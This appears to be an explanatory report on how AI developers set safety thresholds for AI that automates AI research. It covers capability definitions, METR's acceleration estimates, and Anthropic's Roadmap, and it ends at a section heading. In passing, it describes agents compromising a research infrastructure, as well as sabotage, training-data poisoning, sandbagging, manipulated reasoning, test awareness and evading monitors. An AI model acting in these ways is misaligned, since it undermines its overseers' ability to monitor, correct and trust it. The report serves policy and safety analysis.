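# Safety for today's AI models and preparation for AI that automates AI research

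## What automated AI research is and why developers treat it as a separate case

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already do part of their research this way and expect to do more. Their safety work therefore covers both their current models, which can help a user write malware or cheat on tasks they are given, and a future system that could fully automate AI research. That system, which does not exist yet, would be able to do everything a developer's researchers and research engineers do, including choosing what to study and judging what the results mean.

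### How developers build, test and use a frontier model

Developers train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and code. Developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a version in which the scores come from a second model that imitates the preferences of paid human raters. Developers also train models on simulated tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and use software or another model to score the attempts.

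Around the time of release, staff test what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a company's network, and how it tends to behave. The behavioural tests, called the alignment assessment, look for deception and other harmful tendencies. But researchers at the leading companies frequently use new models for their own work before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues' report on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research on the next model is therefore among a new model's first uses.

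Alignment is the attempt to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. The other protections are there in case alignment fails or a user tries to misuse the model. Safeguards stop or detect dangerous use. A typical one is a classifier, a model that reads requests and blocks dangerous ones, such as those for weapon designs. Monitoring means watching what models do while they work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has two layers of monitoring for its internal agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), with an online monitor that checks each action before it takes effect and an offline one that reviews the activity afterwards. Containment limits what a model can reach, for instance by running it on machines with no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026),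 the company tightened containment after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, shutting down the container service it used for training and restoring it with heavy restrictions.

### From coding assistant to full automation

Toner and colleagues divide AI research by its two main job titles, research scientist and research engineer. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, decide which ideas deserve computing power and try to explain unexpected results. Research engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing, track down bugs, build simulated environments and collect data. Current models help most with engineering, especially coding, and each new generation has taken on tasks that previously needed a person.

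Toner and colleagues use "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from a programmer's autocomplete to a company with no human researchers. Because the term is so broad, it helps to ask who chooses the question, who does the work and who judges the result in any given system.

| Step | Chooses the question | Does the work | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | People | People, with some AI-written code | People |
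| Research agent | People | AI, with people stepping in | People |
| Self-directed researcher | AI, within aims that people set | AI | AI, under human supervision |
| Full automation | AI | AI | AI |

Benchmarks are reasonably good at showing whether an agent can finish an assigned task. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a prerequisite for original research, but it is weak evidence that a system could have chosen the paper's research question.

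Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, has a finer scale, which Anthropic uses for its own reporting. It runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. An AL5 system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution on its own.

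### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in late 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". This met a deadline that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and need less human input. OpenAI still wants humans to supervise it, so even the 2028 goal is not full automation.

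The evidence OpenAI published for the milestone is mixed. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether the agent had succeeded, where it could establish the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and the definition of the intern includes tasks of several days. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI did all the measuring itself and calls its efforts preliminary.

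Press coverage focused on a different number: by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated this by converting the agents' running time into eight-hour days, regardless of what the agents produced. Kahn therefore overstated the figure by taking it to mean more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek interpreted it better, as a reflection of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

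On 17 September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes a set of metrics for other developers to adopt. One is the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that applies Epoch's scale to internal work records such as Slack messages. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

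The 26% figure is the share of the work in which Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction, with a person supervising. This is much less than doing a quarter of the research alone. That work also did not necessarily account for 26% of the next model's improvement, since some tasks matter far more than others.

Newer figures, the only ones here from outside the companies, come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. From August to late October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's researchers. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno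 a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers told METR that the work advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the newest model made them up to twelve times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

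The doubling is an outside party's expert judgement, which is more reliable than a company's account of itself but less reliable than a result that others can reproduce. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic had the right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

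By the autumn of 2026, the two companies had moved well past the coding assistant step of the four and were using research agents at scale. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper for the RAND Corporation, that no developer had disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. "Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI systems repeatedly building better versions of themselves. Anthropic has sketched three futures: the trend stalls, efficiency keeps growing while people keep control of the direction, or self-improvement becomes complete. According to The Decoder, the company places itself in the second.

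### Three reasons for a separate case

Toner and colleagues note that some observers see this as ordinary progress in tools and compare AI in a human-run laboratory to the arrival of modern programming languages. Workshop participants reached no consensus on whether progress will speed up or level off, but they broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible and warrants preparation now. The developers lean towards treating automated research as a special case. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists it as a risk in its own right because it could amplify the other three risks, which include cyberattacks and loss of control.

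Developers treat automated AI research as a separate case partly because research models help build and test their successors. An employee of a leading company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Models also filter training data and grade answers on a very large scale. If a research model introduces a flaw into the next model's training, the flaw can remain after the developer withdraws the research model, whereas withdrawing a chatbot stops its bad advice.

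Such a flaw could be accidental or deliberate. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised a research agent could subtly influence later systems, because these agents have insider-level access to a company's code, data and models. The blog post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems might themselves sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future models. Toner and colleagues call scenarios with misaligned goals more speculative, which seems fair, but research agents already have the access a misaligned model would need.

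Pace is another reason. Automation leaves people less time to review the research and probably fewer outputs they can read. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, and of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that Anthropic's offline monitor flags each week, about 50 reach a person. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Nobody can yet say whether safety work is falling behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not capture whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes metrics to fill the gap.

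Limited computing power also slows AI research, and the tasks that AI does worst will slow it further as they take up a growing share of researchers' effort. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle large enough to stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

The pace of research also blurs the line between today's models and AI that automates research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, the company's regular account of the risks of its models, and objected that its argument missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. METR's November estimate suggests that this speedup has begun. If the estimate is right, the pace of research doubled while people were still choosing the research questions.

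The remaining reason is that full automation could make the evidence for a model's safety less reliable. Developers use tests to judge whether a model is safe, and people currently design most of the important tests and interpret the results. AI already does some of the judging. For example, an AI classifier produced the success rates behind OpenAI's research intern. Under full automation, AI systems would write the tests, run them and interpret the results. If those systems are aligned, they may well do better safety research than people could. But the tests are supposed to establish whether they are aligned, and a misaligned system could produce the same reassuring report as an aligned one.

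People can still check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on this check is "progressively diminishing". According to Kahn, advanced models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and models sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

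Developers have to decide how to split their rules, staff, computing power and time between the models they run today and the research systems they expect. They also have to work out which of their current practices, from alignment training to the arguments they make for a model's safety, would still work once AI does the research.

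## Where developers draw the line and how they test for it

Developers use capability thresholds to separate today's models from systems that automate research. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance in a developer's safety policy, that calls for stronger safety measures. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Six of the twelve had a threshold for automated AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a developer of coding models. Their definitions differ so much that the same company could have crossed the threshold in one policy and still be well short of it in another.

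### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because models are probably strongest there, their ability is easier to assess, and faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

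A model can cross this threshold by passing either a replacement test or a pace test. It passes the replacement test if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Because of this cost limit, a model that is already capable enough could cross the threshold by getting cheaper.

The pace test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double each of two baseline rates. The first is the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research. The second is the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

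"Double the rate" means two years of AI progress in one year, and those yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's worked example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to having 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power with the old algorithms. At double the rate, the gain in one year is 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than the 18 a reader might expect.

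Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker condition. Suppose AI helps only with the algorithms, and computing power still triples each year. If doubled productivity led to twice the algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 9-fold in a year and the total would be 3 × 9 = 27 times, or a year and a half of the old progress. To reach 81 times with the same computing power, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, or three years' worth of the old gains. The 27-fold total is itself a generous estimate, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

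This is also why employees' impressions are a poor guide to whether the threshold has been reached. Even if a researcher really is getting twice as much work done, the company's models may be improving only slightly faster than before.

### How the other developers define it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level when its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is at the Critical level when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research.

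OpenAI considers a model Critical if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, that step would shrink to four weeks, which implies a 2024 figure of about twenty weeks.

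This wording may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

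The developers also have different concerns. Google DeepMind says it is concerned that someone could misuse a model that speeds up AI progress to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. OpenAI is more concerned that new capabilities and risks will appear faster than its staff can find and deal with them. Anthropic shares both concerns and also worries that AI systems might be producing much of the evidence about their own safety.

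Microsoft, Amazon and Magic set their lines close to full automation. At Microsoft's Critical level, a model can automate the whole process of AI research and development for a fraction of what human labour costs. Amazon's threshold is AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of models that pose severe risks. Magic's is either a dramatic acceleration in effective computing power or a model that can effectively replace high-level machine-learning researchers.

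The price limits alone can change the result. A system that did all the research for the same cost as the staff would be within Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's limits but above Microsoft's. At four times that cost, it would be within only Anthropic's limit.

Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and Cohere had no threshold for automated AI research in December 2025. Meta's policy came closest. It recognized that automated research could make a model better at other dangerous tasks, and Meta took this into account when testing for those tasks. Naver and xAI covered loss of control without tying it to research ability. For example, xAI required a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure before release, which has little bearing on whether the model could automate AI research.

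### One company under every definition

A hypothetical company shows how much the definitions differ. Its models are improving at 2.5 times their old rate, and the pace is still rising. AI agents write most of the code and run most of the experiments, which plausibly accounts for most of the speedup, but people still choose the research questions and judge the results. The comparison assumes that the old rate is a fair baseline for every policy. With the numbers in Anthropic's example, this speedup would have raised the company's yearly gain from 9 times to 243 times.

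| Threshold | Has the company crossed it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement test | No, people still do part of the research |
| Anthropic, pace test | Yes, 2.5 is more than 2 |
| OpenAI, High | Probably, although the definition concerns help to researchers and sets no pace |
| OpenAI, Critical | No, a new generation takes eight weeks and the limit is four |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Yes, on any ordinary reading of "substantially" |
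| Google DeepMind, automation | No, the research teams still need people |
| Microsoft, Critical | No |
| Amazon | No |
| Magic | Unclear, since "dramatic" has no number |

The company has passed Anthropic's threshold but is only halfway to OpenAI's Critical level, which requires five times the 2024 pace. The gap is wider than it looks because these rates compound. Five times the rate in Anthropic's example would mean a gain of about 59,000 times per year.

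The cause of the speedup matters too. A speedup that came only from the company buying far more computing power would not meet Anthropic's pace test. Google DeepMind's acceleration level also requires the model to have caused the speedup.

Now suppose that the company's pace has not changed for years, but that without AI a chip shortage would have cut it to 40% of its current level. AI again makes research 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic discussed such a case before its July revision and decided that it would not count. It reasoned that if other factors keep slowing research as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue without accelerating.

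That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But it also means AI could take over most of a company's research without triggering the pace test, as long as the overall pace stayed the same. The replacement test would catch this only once AI could do the rest of the work too.

### Why research tests stopped giving clear answers

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer usually starts with a task suite, a fixed set of research problems, each scored separately. METR gives MLE-bench and RE-Bench as public examples that can measure how well agents do machine-learning engineering. Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

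These tests are much better at ruling a threshold out than at showing that a model has reached it. A model that cannot do a day's engineering cannot replace a research team, but one that can might still be unable to pick a worthwhile question or notice that a month of experiments has gone wrong. So when models start passing nearly every test, the suite has saturated and no longer supports a conclusion either way. CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published papers, has already saturated.

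A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own practice and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by using a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or, if it can't, by assuming the highest score the model could plausibly have reached.

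Anthropic's thresholds have changed repeatedly as the tests have weakened. Its first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could replicate themselves and adapt without help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

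In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling the level out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

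Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels with a single threshold for automated research. The new pace test was whether two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, were compressed into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubled progress or doubled productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. The July revision excluded the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. In the notes to that revision, Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning difficult to make measurable.

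The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just when it could hardly show that its models were below it, and the replacement test that remains is much harder to meet. But the danger that Anthropic had associated with AI R&D-4 was mainly sabotage by models working inside the company, and the current policy has a separate threshold for that. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, once they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model can meet this threshold with only a moderate ability to act on its own and to deceive.

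Anthropic has kept an early threshold for sabotage, but it has no threshold for the pace of research until that pace doubles. The new threshold is a clear number, but measuring it is no easier than making the old comparison with a junior researcher.

### What developers use instead

As the task suites fail, developers turn to staff surveys, trend lines and expert judgement. Surveys are quick and the people answering know the work, but METR gave very little weight to Anthropic employees' guesses about how much faster the newest model made them. The calculation with 27 and 81 is another reason for caution, because even an accurate estimate of personal productivity has to be converted into an estimate of overall progress, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

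Trend lines are closer to what the pace test requires. The developer plots the ability of successive models over time, works out how steep the line was before AI contributed much, and checks whether it has become twice as steep. This method needs a measure of ability that does not saturate. It also needs several models released after the change, because one strong release can look like a new trend.

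OpenAI's candidate for such a measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better, and perplexity can keep falling after models have passed every test people set them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for thresholds shared by all developers. OpenAI has also published how its models' perplexity has changed over time.

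Perplexity could help show whether progress has sped up, but not whether AI caused it. That part of Anthropic's test depends on how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe, so it has to rest on expert judgement. Anthropic requires only that a large role for automation be "plausible", which is a sensible standard because the cause is so hard to prove. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

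### Had Anthropic crossed its own line by late 2026?

Anthropic's Risk Reports must state whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, and give the evidence and reasoning. The company published one in August 2026, with redactions. In September, the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. The two statements are compatible because a few months of fast progress are not yet a sustained trend.

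METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Even if the 80% figure is very uncertain, it easily makes a large role for automation plausible. Whether Anthropic has passed the pace test therefore depends mostly on whether progress has really doubled.

METR's figure does not settle that, because its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold. The figure could be too high for this purpose, since it covers well-defined tasks while the policy concerns capabilities as a whole, and models may well improve faster on tasks that are easy to score. It could also be too low. If AI was already speeding up research during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, the increase over a period without AI's help would be larger than METR's figure. Anthropic was probably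 close to its threshold by the autumn, but the available measurements are too rough to show which side it was on.

The replacement test is clearer. None of Anthropic's research in August was at AL5, the level on Epoch's scale at which no human is involved. In late November, Amodei said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

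Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is compulsory only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, although the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. When the evidence is this ambiguous, the company therefore decides whether it must be reviewed. OpenAI also decides internally. A group within the company recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee.

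### The problem of finding out too late

A weakness of a threshold based on the pace of progress is that a developer may learn it has crossed the line only some time afterwards. This delay does the most harm when progress is fastest, which is also when the threshold matters most. If OpenAI reached five times its 2024 pace and waited three months to be sure that the pace would last, its models would improve as much in that time as they would have in fifteen months at the old rate. A developer that doubled its pace and waited six months would make a year's progress at the old rate.

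Both companies have partly allowed for this. Anthropic's pace test covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could in principle apply before any speedup shows in the trend. But someone would have to establish that the agent was better than the best human scientists at choosing and interpreting research, and the existing task suites mostly cover engineering. Acting on a forecast would also be difficult, because a company with a strong commercial interest in continuing would have to restrict itself over something that had not happened yet.

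Another answer is to add earlier thresholds. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to adopt thresholds that come sooner or are easier to measure, with less demanding requirements attached, but it had not done so in the July version. OpenAI already has an earlier stage, its High level, which it describes as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. This stage is meant to ensure that the large investments in safety and security are well under way before a model reaches Critical.

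Earlier triggers would help only if they were easier to measure than the thresholds they come before. AI R&D-4 was an earlier trigger, but as models approached it, whether they had reached it became a matter of opinion. The same could happen with High, since no test shows whether a model helps every researcher in the company as much as a mid-career engineer would.

A better trigger would be something a company can count or look up in its records, such as the share of research that AI leads or the use of a model without human supervision. Anthropic already has one rule like this. Its Risk Reports cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whether or not anyone has shown that progress has doubled. The rule only requires reporting on the model, but whether it applies is much harder to dispute than a rate of progress.

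A company can also set a rule that applies without a trigger. In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. That is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended, according to The Straits Times, but the wait applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has crossed a line.

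Developers could also draw the line at the point where people can no longer tell what a model is doing. Google DeepMind takes an exploratory version of this approach in its levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second when this remains true even when someone monitors its outputs, including its written reasoning.

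OpenAI's November proposal takes a similar approach. Before passing the first shared threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, which OpenAI has found harder as models have become more capable. Such a line would depend less on measuring the speed of research, but it would require a reliable test of whether monitoring works on a model that may be able to hide what it is doing.

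## What the written safety plans promise now and for later

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had already warned investors in its share prospectus that this might be imminent. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to state that it had happened. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the 9 November system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain.

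Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed the threshold earlier, by 15 July, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from figures in the unredacted report, just short of the doubling that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

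The measures that Anthropic planned for later are now due, and they are spread over two documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy links each threshold to safety measures, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, sets goals with target dates.

### Anthropic's plans for weapons and sabotage

The core of the policy is a table that lists thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do about each one, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The recommendations for all developers are usually more demanding than Anthropic's plans for itself. Anthropic uses them to guide its planning but writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

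The table begins with AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and a constant search for jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards). Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard continuously, but does not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

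The next case is AI that could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. The argument would then also have to cover well-funded teams. Anthropic thinks this would take security roughly equal to the fourth of the RAND Corporation's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Its own plan is more modest. The company would extend protections at least as strong as today's to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. Unlike in the previous case, it does not say that it expects to meet the industry standard.

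The next topic in the table is sabotage, especially by models working inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to describe the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports. Developers in general should argue that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first this argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do. As models improve, the argument will probably need code review, limits on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard too, but warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

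### What changes when AI automates research

For automated research, Anthropic has five plans of its own:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, a state it calls "eyes on everything"
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, and test whether the assessments themselves work
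- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them
- report on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

The recommendation for the industry is that each developer argue three things. The first is that no user or thief, including one backed by a leading state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The second is that no malicious employee, including the chief executive, could do so. The third is that its models have not picked up dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

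To keep an automated research system under control, Anthropic expects developers to need "similar measures" to those it recommends against sabotage by present models, "but to a greater degree". The tools would therefore be those already in use: restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's tendencies. The policy does not specify how much more of each would be enough because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it cannot yet give much detail on what safety at this level will require.

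Anthropic adds a much higher standard of evidence. By then, AI systems might be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic wants the analysis to consider carefully whether they have tampered with it. To meet this standard, the staff who approve a model's use would need some important evidence that the model could not have tampered with, or a good reason to think they would have noticed any tampering.

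That requirement is sensible, but Anthropic's plan may make it harder to meet. There is too much activity for people to read, so "eyes on everything" depends on AI to analyse the records. If that AI shares the flaws of the AI it monitors, complete records alone will not help much. They would still help investigators who later had reason to suspect a particular model, provided the models could not alter them.

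Anthropic is also less confident about its own compliance for more powerful systems. For known weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet the standard it recommends to others. For automated research, it writes only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which a company can do while still being unsafe, and that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

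The November decision also reveals an ambiguity in the policy. The policy requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports only when Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, but the company based its decision on models it expects to have. On a literal reading, the company could be past its threshold without having any model that triggers the review. This may make little difference while METR is reviewing Anthropic's work anyway, but it would matter if that arrangement ended.

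### The Roadmap's three stages

Anthropic's Roadmap describes the measures it expects to have in place at three stages: today, the next few months, and automated research.

In the text on today's models, dated 22 February 2026, Anthropic judges that its alignment assessments and monitoring are good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low, though not negligible. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research then but about a quarter of it by August, so Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a better guide to the current risk. Among the limitations of its argument about sabotage, Anthropic lists that it may underestimate how well models can act covertly. It may also underestimate how common evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it) is.

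The Roadmap's stage for the next few months covers only chemical and biological weapons, and repeats the policy's plan for them. For AI research, the Roadmap therefore has measures for the present and for systems that cross the automated-research threshold, but none specifically for the period in between, when AI leads a growing share of the research and people still choose the questions. Anthropic spent most of 2026 in that period.

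Anthropic thought the last stage could plausibly arrive "as soon as early 2027" and expected to achieve most of its goals by then. The table lists the main goals and their status in late November 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental security projects | 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Upholding Claude's constitution in training and testing | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, no successor yet |
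| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Finding jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Policy framework for the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

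If dramatic acceleration arrives in early 2027, the internal records could be ready just in time. But the goal is to be "moving toward" the desired state, so Anthropic could reasonably say it had met the goal before the records were complete. The automated investigations will start with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products, so at first they won't cover most of what a research agent does inside the company.

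The clearest mismatch is in the broad security improvements. Anthropic has a list of changes that would make it harder to steal its models or interfere with their training, and aims to complete a strong majority of them by July 2027. That is several months after the date when it thought automated research might begin, and almost eight months after it decided that it had met the threshold. In October it expanded the goal to include the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platform. These additions make sense for a company building its own data centres, but they leave more to do by the same date.

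The date could still be early enough, because Anthropic based its November decision partly on future models, and the most dangerous of those may not exist until later in 2027. But the goals were meant to be finished before such models arrived, so relying on the models being late removes the plan's safety margin.

### The goal Anthropic finished early and the one it dropped

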